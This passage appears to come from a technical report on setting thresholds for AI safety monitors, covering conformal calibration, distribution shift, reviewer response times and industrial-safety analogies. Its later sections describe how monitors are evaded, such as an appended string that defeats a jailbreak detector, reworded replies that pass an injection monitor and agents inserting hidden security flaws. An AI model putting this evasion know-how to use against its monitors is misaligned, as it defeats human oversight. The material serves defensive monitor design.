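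In the main tests the guarantees concerned false alarms, and they mostly held, except that one version of *E-valuator* exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. Conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions than high-probability control, as expected from its weaker guarantee. The *E-valuator* monitors caught at least as many wrong solutions as the single thresholds, but much later than the single thresholds, which raised alarms about halfway through a solution. Earlier alarms are more useful for a trip because it can only prevent what hasn't happened yet.

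The quality of the score mattered more than the method of setting the threshold. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs. They caught fewer than 80% on the attack conversations, where a general-purpose safety model provided the scores. The study also tried using the language model's own confidence in its words, which requires no separate scoring model. With a false-alarm target near 30%, this caught about half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the separate scoring model. The false-alarm guarantee held in both cases, but that doesn't show that a monitor catches failures, because one that never raises an alarm would also meet the target.

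The test that controlled misses is more relevant to Example A. Both single-threshold methods kept misses within the target, and according to the study, no other known monitor for language models has such a guarantee. At low miss targets, however, false alarms were frequent, more so for Claude than for Mistral. The guarantee protects the hard limit, but the company still has to find out whether it can tolerate the number of sessions these alarms would stop.

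### Why a session needs its own calibration

A monitor that checks every step of a session has many chances to fire. Suppose a harmless session has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of reaching the trip threshold. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false trip is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. The chance is lower if the steps' scores rise and fall together, but the company can't work out how much lower from data on single steps alone.

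Per-step calibration also distorts the miss rate. Most steps in a harmful session are ordinary, such as opening a folder or reading a file. To catch 95% of the steps in harmful sessions, the company would have to set the trip threshold so low that most harmless sessions would reach it too. It needs to catch only one step per harmful session, provided it does so in time.

One way to control false trips over a session is to divide the allowance among the steps. With a 5% allowance and 50 steps, each step gets 0.1%. This keeps the session's false-trip rate within the allowance, but it is stricter than necessary because it adds up the rates for each step as if no session could have false trips at more than one step. It also needs much more data, since conformal risk control can't support a 0.1% target with fewer than 999 harmless sessions.

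It is better to reduce each session to its highest score and calibrate on those scores, as Example A does. A session trips if and only if its highest score reaches the threshold, so the calculation covers every step at once. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared the two approaches for detecting when an image generator, which builds a picture over many steps, is copying a picture from its training data. With a 10% false-alarm target and one of the paper's detection scores, dividing the allowance produced 3.0% false alarms and using the highest score produced 9.1%. Both caught every copied picture, but the second caught them earlier. The result is only an analogy for agents, since copied pictures seem to have been easy to detect.

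*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, had a similar problem. Its target was for the agent to hold back unnecessarily in no more than 5% of time windows. It missed this target when calibrated on separate windows, but met it on both sets of engine data when calibrated on whole trajectories, each the full record of one run of a machine. The guarantee didn't cover a third dataset because the method needed 19 trajectories and the dataset had only two, each of which counts as one case regardless of how many windows it contains.

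For a harmful session, the company in Example A should calibrate on the highest score reached by the time the harm occurs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robots, similarly counts a failing run as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. If a session scores 0.3 until the agent has copied the customer records and 0.95 afterwards, the company should record 0.3. Recording 0.95 would count the theft as caught even though the monitor had failed to prevent it.

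The threshold can change during a session. The robot study describes a band that follows the average score of successful runs over time and widens where those runs vary more. Calibration then sets the height of the whole band so that a successful run has the chosen probability of staying below it from start to finish. This could suit an agent whose scores normally rise during a session, although *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* points out that a single threshold is simpler and demands less of the calibration data.

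### Tied and saturated scores

The calculations so far assume that the company can place the trip anywhere on the scale, but many monitors don't allow that. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) notes that commercial moderation services often return categories such as low, medium and high, or whole numbers from 0 to 7, instead of probabilities.

Suppose the monitor in Example A returned only low, medium and high. Of the 200 harmful sessions, 3 peak at low, 25 at medium and 172 at high. A trip at high would miss 28 sessions, far more than the four that high-probability control allows. A trip at medium would miss only three, but it would stop every harmless session that reaches medium. The trip could not be set between these two levels. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same effect in a model that states its own confidence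 in coarse steps. The method still controlled the risk, but the accuracy it achieved plateaued at several levels instead of following the target closely.

Saturation is worse because it can leave no usable threshold. A score is saturated when many sessions reach the top of the scale, where no threshold can separate them. If 15% of harmless sessions get the maximum score, any threshold that can trip at all will stop at least those 15%, so the company can't meet a false-trip target of 10% however many calibration cases it collects.

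Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, asked language models acting as monitors to rate agents' sessions for suspicion from 1 to 10, and allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless sessions. When the attack was a harmful task split into innocent-looking requests, two of the monitors caught about 95% of harmful sessions within that limit. When it was prompt injection, where a malicious instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, the same two monitors could not get their false-alarm rates below 63% and 86%.

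This is probably because every session in the second test contained a malicious instruction, and the harmless sessions were those in which the agent ignored it. A monitor that rates the content of the conversation will tend to give both kinds a high score. Pramod and colleagues fixed this in one of the monitors by changing its instructions rather than its threshold. When told to judge the agent's actions instead of the content, it caught 99.7% of harmful sessions within the 10% allowance.

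Averaging can help with ties but not always with saturation. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings from most of their models, which increases the number of possible scores from ten to 46. If the model answers 10 all five times, though, the mean is still 10. A company should therefore plot the scores of its harmless sessions and check how many are at the maximum before it collects hundreds of harmful cases.

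Even without ties, the scores of harmful and harmless sessions may overlap too much for any threshold to meet both a miss target and a false-alarm target. The robot study tests each candidate threshold against both targets and returns no threshold if none meets both. The company then knows to improve the monitor or reconsider its targets before putting the system into service.

### Tuning a penalty instead of a cut-off

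A trip stops a session or lets it continue. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more gradual control for agents that can choose between several actions. One of the options is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score every option. The penalty on an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and that overseer's score for the fallback. The system then picks the action with the highest value of:

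usefulness − λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets how cautious the system is. At zero it ignores the overseers, and at a high enough value it always chooses the fallback. Instead of computing λ from a calibration set, Overman and Bayati adjust it after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η is the step size. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful action, so λ settles only when about one action in 20 is harmful.

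The test used 300 real software bugs. An agent wrote three fixes for each bug, and the most thorough one had a 50% chance of carrying secret instructions to insert a security flaw. The least thorough fix was the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model scored each fix after seeing only four random files from the project.

| Setting | Fixes deployed with a flaw | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
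| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its 5% target almost exactly, but to do so the system gave up most of the agent's ability. It solved 2.3 percentage points more bugs than the fallback, out of a possible gain of 17 points, even though 45% of the thorough fixes had no flaw. The overseers evidently couldn't tell many of these clean fixes from the flawed ones.

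Overman and Bayati prove that a system needs less caution when its overseers are more discriminating. Let B be the most usefulness any action can offer over the fallback, and κ the smallest penalty on any harmful action. The system never chooses a harmful action if λ is at least B/κ. If B is 0.6 and κ is 0.3, λ must be at least 2. If better overseers raise κ to 1.2, λ can drop to 0.5, and the system can choose more of the useful actions that overseers mildly dislike. Errors in the overseers' scores reduce this benefit. If the errors can be as large as 0.45, κ could fall by twice that, to 0.3, which would raise the required λ back to 2. This is a mathematical bound, and the experiments didn't measure how λ changes with the quality of the overseers.

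In its current form, the method would not suit Example A. The system needs feedback on whether harm occurred after each action, or within a limited delay, but a company may discover a data theft months later or never. The system also learns caution by letting some harm happen, so Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Its target is also a share of all actions, whereas Example A limits the share of harmful sessions that get through. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a company could let every harmful session pass and still be far below 5% of all sessions.

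### Exchangeable cases

Every guarantee in this section, except Overman and Bayati's, assumes that the calibration cases and the cases in use are exchangeable. This means that if someone shuffled a new harmful session in among the calibration sessions, the scores would not reveal which one was new. The argument about 201 equally likely positions depends on this. Overman and Bayati's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, because the system keeps correcting itself based on the harm it observes. In a test where the share of sabotaged fixes jumped from 20% to 80%, the rate of deployed flaws stayed at 6.1% against a 5% target.

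For the other methods, the calibration set needs to be representative, however large it is. If the 59 harmful sessions in Example A are variations on six staged attacks, the company effectively has closer to six cases than 59. If they all come from programmers, the 5% figure holds for programmers but may not hold for accountants. *ConfGuard* states the requirement for its own machines, saying that the calibration fleet "has to come from the regimes the monitor will see."

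## Leaving margin for distribution shift

If the company in Example A opens its agent to accountants, it can't measure how far the accountants' harmful sessions differ from the 200 in the calibration set until they have used the agent for a while. The company has to choose its margin before then, and the margin has to be wide enough to cover the shift until someone detects it.

### How far calibrated rates can move

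*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a monitor meant to catch malicious instructions as they spread between AI agents by email. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the emails the agent has read and raises an alert if the wording overlaps too much. Copied wording can mean that an instruction is spreading, but people also ask agents to quote emails or reuse templates.

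For each of two language models, Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies for calibration and another 192 for testing. Both sets were split equally among the same four tasks: acknowledging an email, quoting it, paraphrasing it and reusing it as a template. The sets used different request templates, 24 in each, and source emails in different formats. Xiao put the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, which allows at most three alerts on the calibration replies, or under 2%. Neither model produced any, so the four highest scores must have been tied. On the test replies, the threshold produced 15 alerts for gpt-6-luna (7.81%) and 69 for gpt-6.1-sol (35.94%).

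The monitor also caught fewer attacks at the calibrated threshold. In a separate test, 19 of Luna's replies passed on a planted instruction that two other agents then carried out. The monitor caught 11 of these replies at its default threshold and only one at the calibrated threshold.

Bad luck in the calibration set could explain Luna's false-alert rate of 7.81%, but probably not Sol's 35.94%. If the 192 calibration replies were independent, zero alerts would rule out a true rate above 1.5% with 95% confidence. Replies to the same template are probably alike, though, so the set may be only about as informative as 24 independent replies, and zero alerts in 24 rules out only rates above 11.7%. Luna's rate is below that limit, while Sol's is about three times as high as the limit. In an earlier round, where calibration and test replies shared their templates, there were no false alerts on the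 test replies.

The templates and the email formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the rise. Xiao also wrote the source emails by hand, and half the tasks involved heavy copying, so the percentages don't predict how often the monitor would raise false alerts on real email.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with real users' prompts. The study tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Most of the detectors read the model's internal activity. The researchers set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from a curated dataset, then applied them to prompts that people had typed into chatbots. One detector, MTK, raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate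 of up to about 9%. The false-alarm rate was lower when the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small sets of real users' prompts, so the main problem was the kind of prompt used for calibration, not the small number of them.

At its original threshold, MTK's detection rate on the model Llama 2 averaged 96.5% across twelve kinds of jailbreak, but that threshold would have flagged nearly a quarter of real users' prompts. Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% and lowered the average detection rate to 57.0%.

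These results concern false alarms, but the hard limit in Example A concerns misses. A shift that raises the scores of harmless sessions uses up the operating margin, while one that lowers the scores of harmful sessions uses up the margin below the hard limit. The second kind of shift is harder to notice because a miss produces no alarm.

No margin can compensate for some distribution shifts. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested safety probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on a different set of images and requests from the one they were trained on. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on the original set produced up to 79.5% on the new one. Even with the best threshold that kept false alarms on the new set within 5%, the probes caught only 6.9% to 14.8% of harmful cases, while probes trained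 on the new set caught 34.4% to 88.9%. Moving the threshold couldn't help because the old probes no longer ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, so the remedy was new training data.

Slack in the threshold helps when the ranking survives the shift. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, took thresholds calibrated on one dataset and applied them to others. The violation rate stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. It had been well below 15% on the calibration data, and this slack offset much of the effect of the shift but reduced efficiency. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, by contrast, thresholds from conformal risk control missed their target in 14 of 16 transfers. That method leaves little slack by design, though the test was also harder because the models' ordinary error rate was above the target.

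### A worst case over a stated set of shifts

One way to choose the margin is to state how much the traffic may change and then prepare for the worst change within that range. Let p(x) be the share of harmful sessions of type x in the population behind the calibration set, and q(x) the share in use. Suppose no type of harmful session becomes more than G times as common, so that q(x) ≤ G × p(x) for every x. The miss rate is the total share of the types that the monitor misses:

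miss rate in use = Σ q(x) over missed types ≤ G × Σ p(x) over missed types = G × calibration miss rate

G is a bound on the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). To stay within 5% in use, the company has to calibrate to 5%/G. The same calculation as before, with no misses and 95% confidence, gives the smallest usable calibration set.

| G | Miss rate to calibrate to | Harmful sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
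| 1 (no shift) | 5% | 59 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 119 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 179 |
| 5 | 1% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 598 |

With 200 harmful sessions and G = 3, the company can accept no misses in the calibration set, down from four. The trip threshold drops from the fifth-lowest score, about 0.39, to the lowest, about 0.35. Suppose quiet thefts then rise from 7% of harmful sessions to 21%, but their scores stay the same. At the old threshold, the expected miss rate would triple from 2.5% to 7.5%, exceeding the limit. At the new threshold, it would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%.

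The factor G covers only harmful sessions that could have appeared in calibration. If accountants' payroll thefts score 0.2 and nothing like them existed among the programmers, p(x) is zero and no value of G is large enough. An additive bound can cover a small share of such cases. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that the error rate in use is at most the calibration error rate plus d, a distance between the calibration and use distributions. If up to 3% of harmful sessions are of a new kind, d is at most 3 percentage points, so to stay within its 5% limit the company would calibrate to 2%, which requires 149 harmful sessions. It can also combine the two allowances. With G = 3 and up to 2% new kinds, it has to calibrate to 1%, because 3 × 1% + 2% = 5%. If new kinds could make up 5% or more, the bound cannot justify any threshold.

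The best-known general method limits the average change instead of the largest. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, consider every distribution within a distance ρ (rho) of the calibration data and set the threshold for the worst of them. This is called distributionally robust conformal prediction. For one common distance, half the average of (q(x)/p(x) − 1)², a calibration miss rate of m can rise to:

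m + √(2ρ × m × (1 − m))

Suppose the ratios typically differ from 1 by about 32%, which makes ρ equal to 0.05. The company would then have to calibrate to 1.35% and would need 221 harmful sessions. This is stricter than what G = 3 requires, even though a typical difference of 32% sounds milder, because a limit on the average difference still allows a rare type of session to become much more common. In the worst case, the sessions that the monitor misses become 3.7 times as frequent.

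Cauchois and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the real shift is no larger than ρ, and weakens gradually beyond it. They call the choice of distance a longstanding problem. They suggest finding the parts of the existing data where the model does worst and making ρ large enough to cover them, because future data could shift at least that far. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) reduces the margin needed by separating changes in the inputs from changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. For the company, more accountants would change the inputs, while a new privacy rule that makes a routine export harmful would change how inputs relate to outcomes. Usage records would reveal at least part of the change in inputs, so the company would have less to guess.

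If the company knows the new mix in advance, it can use weighted conformal methods. Suppose the calibration set contains 160 harmful sessions from programmers and 40 from accountants, and the company expects equal numbers in use. Each programmer's session gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each accountant's session a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so missing one accountant's session counts as two and a half misses. The weighting makes the estimate less precise. A standard rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives about 128 for these 200 sessions.

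*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for known weights, but notes that large weights may require more calibration data and that estimating the weights adds error. The company can estimate a ratio for accountants and programmers by counting them, but estimating one for every possible session is much harder, and the company has no data on customers it has never served.

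### The spread across groups left out of calibration

Another approach is to compute a separate trip threshold for each group the company has data on, such as programmers, analysts and support staff. The company then uses the spread of these thresholds to estimate how much the right threshold might differ for the next group.

Published thresholds can vary widely across datasets and models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a malicious-prompt classifier on each dataset after leaving that dataset out of the training data. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. On a score that combines false alarms and misses, using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lost 17 percentage points on one dataset and less than one point on two others. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) recomputed its pass mark for intact safety training with each of 14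 language models left out in turn. The pass mark ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, and the recomputed pass marks classified only ten of the 14 models correctly.

Suppose the company finds trip thresholds of 0.41, 0.39, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.33 for five groups of customers, and sets the trip at 0.33. If a sixth group is no more unusual than the others, it has a one in six chance of needing a lower threshold than any of them. With k groups the chance is 1/(k + 1), so the company would need 19 groups to bring it down to 5%. Few companies will have 19 groups with enough harmful sessions in each, and the accountants may well be more unusual than the groups the company already serves.

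If the company sets the threshold so that the trip misses at most 5% of harmful sessions even in the worst known group, it will miss at most 5% in any mixture of the known groups. The company then doesn't have to guess the mix, but it needs at least 59 harmful sessions from each group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives some support for working by group. It set separate thresholds for different kinds of data in an agent's tool calls, such as credentials, and violations stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% through nine stages of shifting data. These thresholds also worked better than a single threshold on tools left out of calibration, though the guarantee no longer applied there.

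An average detection rate can hide a type of attack that the monitor almost always misses. At a 5% false-alarm setting on Llama 3, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK averaged 74.2% detection across jailbreak families, but caught 95.6% of one family and 0.2% of another. A small change in the threshold can determine whether a monitor catches a whole family. On Llama 2, lowering the threshold raised detection of the poorly detected family from 11.4% to 100%, while false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A company might miss this option if it looked only at the average instead of plotting detection by family.

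### A bounding estimate for Example B

An operator that lacks data on other groups can use a bounding estimate, as reactor engineers do. Suppose the chatbot in Example B is about to launch in several new languages, and the operator judges that the auditors might find only 60% of harmful answers in those languages, instead of 80%. At the hard limit, they would find an average of 30 a week instead of 40, and the old trip threshold of 30 finds would miss 48% of weeks at the limit.

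The exact Poisson calculation gives a new trip threshold of 21 finds, which misses 3.5% of weeks at the limit. A threshold of 22 would miss 5.4%. The table shows how the threshold depends on the pessimistic value. Its false-trip figures are for normal weeks before any shift, which average 15 finds.

| Auditors' success rate, at worst | Finds at the limit | Trip at | False trips in normal weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
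| 80% | 40 | 30 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 70% | 35 | 26 | 1 in 160 |
| 60% | 30 | 21 | 1 in 12 |
| 50% | 25 | 17 | 1 in 3 |

With the trip threshold at 21 finds, about 8% of normal weeks produce a false trip, or roughly four a year, and each one disables some of the chatbot's functions. These false trips are mainly a problem while the shift has not happened. If the auditors' success rate fell to 60% and the chatbot were no more harmful than before, the auditors would find about 11 harmful answers in a normal week, and false trips would drop to about one every three years.

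With a larger sample, using the pessimistic 60% figure would cause almost no false trips. At 200,000 audited answers a week, the limit at 60% corresponds to 120 finds and the trip threshold to 102, while a normal week at 80% would produce 60 finds. However, the larger sample would not show whether 60% is pessimistic enough.

Safety professionals use bounding estimates in the same way when a laboratory can't measure a low concentration precisely. *Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2011), guidance from the British and Dutch societies for workplace hygiene, suggests running the compliance test three times with different substitutes for the unmeasurable readings, and failing the workplace if any run fails. An operator could treat the auditors' success rate similarly, by calculating the trip threshold for every rate that a reviewer finds plausible and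 using the lowest.

### A fixed fraction of the limit

The simplest margin is a fixed fraction, such as half the limit. US workplace regulators proposed this in the 1970s for about 400 airborne chemicals. If an employer's measurement reached half the permissible exposure, called the "action level", the employer would have to start measuring regularly and train the workers concerned. The action level was closer to an alarm than a trip, because work could continue. Employers would measure exposure at least every two months for workers between the action level and the limit, and every month for those above the limit.

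Leidel, Busch and Crouse (1975), in *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability*, explained the statistics behind the proposal. An employer would often judge a worker's exposure from one day's measurement. Instrument error was at most about 20% in 95% of readings, but exposure itself varied much more from day to day as work and ventilation changed. Leidel and colleagues wanted no more than a 5% chance that a worker judged safe was over the limit on at least 5% of days. They calculated that this risk came almost entirely from the variation between days, and that measurement error made a "very minor contribution".

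They described the variation with a geometric standard deviation (GSD). With a GSD of 2, about two-thirds of days have between half and twice the typical exposure. The table gives the risk when one day's measurement is exactly half the limit.

| GSD between days | Chance that at least 5% of days exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 72% |
| 3.0 | 83% |

An action level of half the limit therefore met the 5% target only where the GSD was below about 1.22, and Leidel and colleagues thought very few workplaces were that steady. In their data on gases and vapours, which combined day-to-day variation with other kinds, the median GSD was about 1.55. A GSD of 2 required an action level of only 0.115 of the limit. They considered setting a separate action level for each worker but rejected it because employers would have had to take too many measurements. The proposed level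 of half the limit was a compromise between protection and cost, and the repeated measurements it triggered were meant to catch some of what a single reading missed.

Even these figures depended on a stable pattern of exposure. Leidel and colleagues warned that closed windows in winter, a failing ventilation system or a new production process could raise exposure unexpectedly. These changes are the workplace equivalent of distribution shift, and the statistics behind the action level did not account for them.

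The right fraction also depends on the number of measurements. In later guidance, BOHS accepts a workplace on three readings if all are below a tenth of the limit. An earlier British rule held that controls were "probably good enough" if results were below a third of the limit. BOHS criticises that rule for not specifying how many results an employer needed. Readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 against a limit of 1.0 satisfy it, but leave more than a 30% chance that at least 5% of exposures are over the limit. The rule works reasonably well with a dozen readings from the most exposed workers, if three-quarters of them are below a third of the limit.

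An AI company that inherits a threshold set at a fixed fraction of the limit can work out the assumptions behind it. In Example B, half the limit is 20 finds, close to the 21 calculated from the 60% estimate. A trip at 20 catches 95% of weeks at the limit if the auditors find at least 56% of harmful answers. In Example A, calibrating to half the permitted miss rate is the same as choosing G = 2. The company can then check whether those assumptions suit the new traffic.

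### Are G and the 60% only guesses?

A sceptic can object that G = 3 and a 60% success rate are guesses, and that putting them through exact formulas only hides this. The calculation shows exactly what follows from G = 3 but provides no evidence that G is 3. Readers may even find "calibrated to 1.67% at 95% confidence" more persuasive than an honest "we left some extra room".

The usual reply is that a stated number can be challenged, and this has some merit here because the bound applies to false alarms as well as misses, so published results can be compared with G = 3. MTK's false alarms on real users' prompts reached 5.4 times their nominal rate, and those of the probes moved between sets of images and requests reached almost 16 times theirs. These results come from harmless traffic and deliberately different datasets, so they don't give a value of G for harmful sessions. Smaller changes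 can have smaller effects. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt two standard image tests by following the original procedures, and error rates still rose by 50% to 100%. A company that expects a new profession among its customers to cause little more change than that should have to explain why.

Stating the margin as a number also allows evidence from use to refute it. If G is 3, quiet thefts can make up at most 21% of harmful sessions, up from 7%. Suppose investigators confirm 20 harmful sessions among the new customers, without relying on the monitor to find them, and eight are quiet thefts. Even if the true share were 21%, the chance of eight or more would be about 4%, so the company should no longer rely on G = 3.

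The reply is weaker when the evidence is favourable. Five quiet thefts among the 20 would be consistent with G = 3 but wouldn't confirm it, because some other type of session could have become ten times as common without appearing in so small a sample. The ISA standard requires documented reasons for bounding estimates at reactors. Such reasons help a reviewer find weak assumptions, but they can't replace missing data.

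A company can still see how much its decision depends on the guess. Raising G from 3 to 5 increases the calibration set from 179 harmful sessions to 299, which is expensive but possible. Lowering the auditors' success rate from 60% to 50% would cause a false trip every third week, so the operator of Example B should first pay to measure that rate in the new languages.

### Deliberate evasion

Attackers break most of these bounds because they choose which cases to send. The G bound assumes that no type of harmful session becomes more than G times as common. Suppose one method of theft made up 0.5% of harmful sessions in the calibration population and always escaped the monitor, which caught all the others. If all thieves learn of this method and switch to it, its share rises 200-fold and the miss rate goes from 0.5% to 100%. Thieves have a strong reason to switch, whereas an ordinary change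 of customers would produce such a shift only by accident.

Tehabsim and colleagues show that an attacker may need to change very little to evade a detector. They tested MTK on 850 harmful requests written in a known jailbreak format, with and without a string of text added at the end. On Llama 3, MTK caught 96.9% of the requests without the added text and 0.7% with it. On Mistral, the added text made almost no difference. Nobody had designed these strings to evade MTK, and the study didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. Earlier work it cites found that such attackers can train their prompts to evade detectors that read a model's internal activity.

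The other ways of setting a margin have the same weakness. The spread across past groups gives little guidance about an attacker who studies the monitor before choosing a method. In Example B, attackers can't keep their conversations out of a random sample, but they can ask for harmful answers in a code that the auditors don't recognise. The auditors' success rate could then fall far below 60%, which would lower the weekly count even as the harm increased. In Xiao's experiment, one reworded reply scored only 0.013 on DonkeyRail's scale from 0 to 1, yet two later agents carried out the instruction it contained.

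Overman and Bayati's method withstands an adversary only because it gets prompt feedback on harm. Without that feedback, the company in Example A can use the additive bound and treat every evasive session as a miss. If at most 4% of harmful sessions come from attackers who can evade the monitor, the company has to keep misses among the rest to about 1%. If the share could be 5% or more, no trip threshold on this score can guarantee that the company stays within the hard limit. It would need controls that don't depend on the score, such as blocking the agent from sending files to servers the customer hasn't approved.

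## Placing the alarm: time to respond and alerts people can review

The alarm threshold has to fit between normal readings and the trip. It has to be far enough below the trip to leave the reviewer time to act, which sets the highest workable threshold. Review capacity sets the lowest, because a threshold too close to normal readings produces so many false alarms that real ones wait in a queue or go unread.

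### Process safety time and response time

Process safety time is how long a dangerous process takes to cause harm if nothing stops it. The industrial standard IEC 61511 measures it from the original failure. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic trips, Dearden (2022) measures it from the trip point, because nobody may know when the failure began. Response time is the time from when a threshold is crossed until the danger stops growing. It must be shorter than the process safety time measured from that threshold.

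Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time available with a simple division:

time available = (limit − threshold) / growth rate

Rearranged, this gives a rule for each threshold:

- trip threshold ≤ hard limit − growth rate × automatic response time
- alarm threshold ≤ trip threshold − growth rate × the person's response time

The allowance for reading error comes on top. In the reactor method, the analytical limit already includes the growth allowance for the trip.

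Akintoye and Harrow tested three hazards on a simulated chemical plant. In one, gas leaving a compressor was normally at 62 °C, the alarm was at 80 °C and the equipment's limit was 120 °C. They follow guidance that allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. For the operator to have 20 minutes between the alarm and the limit, the temperature could rise by no more than 2 °C a minute. All three hazards left far less time than the guidance requires, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as protection against any of them.

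Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't always add much time to respond. Another hazard was a pressure rise from a normal 0.6 bar to a limit of 5.3 bar, with the alarm set at 0.9 bar. If the pressure rose at a steady rate, even setting the alarm at the normal 0.6 bar would have added only 7% to the time available.

### Delays in an AI monitor

The table lists the delays in Example A, with invented figures.

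| Step | Automatic trip | Alarm and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor updates the score | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| The score stays high for two more updates | none | 20 seconds |
| A reviewer becomes free, reads the session and decides | none | 30 minutes |
| The software ends the session and its running commands | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 15 seconds | about 31 minutes |

The second row describes a common way to reduce false alarms. The robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for several consecutive frames, so one noisy frame can't trigger it. The monitor's computing time usually matters less. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) timed nine robot monitors and components at between 10 and 776 milliseconds per check, which is negligible compared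 with a person's half-hour response time.

A risk score has no dependable growth rate, because it can jump from 0.2 to 0.9 in one step. The company can instead apply the growth-rate rule to a direct measure of harm, such as the number of customer records an agent has copied to an outside server. Suppose the hard limit is 1,000 records per session and the agent copies 20 a second. It would copy another 300 during the 15-second automatic response, so the trip threshold can be no higher than 700. It would copy more than 36,000 during the reviewer's 31 minutes, so no alarm threshold would give the reviewer enough time to stop it before the limit.

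If the company capped copying at 0.4 records a second, the trip could be at 994 and the alarm at 260, but customers who export data for good reasons would dislike the cap. The company could instead pause exports when the alarm sounds, so the count stops growing while the reviewer reads. Either way, the calculation should use the fastest rate the agent can reach. If the agent can copy 60 records a second in bursts, the trip has to drop from 700 to 100.

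Better alerts can shorten the review. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends telling the person who takes over what the system was doing, which hazard the monitor detected, what actions are available and how much time is left.

### Should the response take under half the available time?

By a common rule of thumb, an automatic response should take less than half the process safety time. The unused half leaves room for the response to slow down as valves stick and sensors get dirty. Dearden calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" and calculates how much slowing it allows over a ten-year service life. A response that initially takes half the process safety time can slow by 10% of its original length each year, or about 7% a year compounded, before it uses all of that time.

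Dearden considers that rate "disconcertingly high" for most equipment. For valves and sensors in clean conditions, he suggests allowing for response time to grow by 2% a year, which multiplies it by 1.22 over ten years. The initial response time could then be up to 82% of the available time. He suggests 2% only because better data is lacking, and recommends checking the real rate with tests after, for example, three, six and twelve months.

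A reviewer's response can slow much faster than a valve's. If alerts arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn, a standard queueing model gives:

average time from alert to decision = average review time / (1 − load)

The load is the share of the reviewer's time that alerts take up. With five-minute reviews, the average time to a decision is 10 minutes at 50% load, 20 minutes at 75% and 50 minutes at 90%. A rise in load from 50% to 75%, which could happen in one busy afternoon, doubles this time and uses up all the room the rule of thumb leaves.

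Some alerts also take much longer than average. In this model, one in 20 takes more than three times the average, which is 30 minutes at 50% load (the figure in the table of delays). A company should measure its reviewers' response times when they are busiest and plan for the slow cases, because half the available time may not be enough margin.

### Harms that leave no time for a person

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured the last moment at which stopping still helps. A robot arm carried a box on a flat tray at full speed. When the box fell off, they repeated the same movement with an emergency stop at different times, until they found the latest stop that kept the box on the tray. They counted any later alarm as an error, even if it correctly predicted the fall.

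In one run the box fell after about 0.86 seconds, too soon for a person to help. The researchers' system slowed the arm automatically as the predicted risk rose. The arm then finished in 1.3 seconds, compared with at least 1.8 seconds if it had moved slowly from the start. A graduated response like this can disrupt a task much less than a full stop.

Other robot hazards develop slowly enough for a person to step in. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) notes that hazards which depend on the meaning of a situation tend to leave more time between the mistake and the harm. One example is a robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater.

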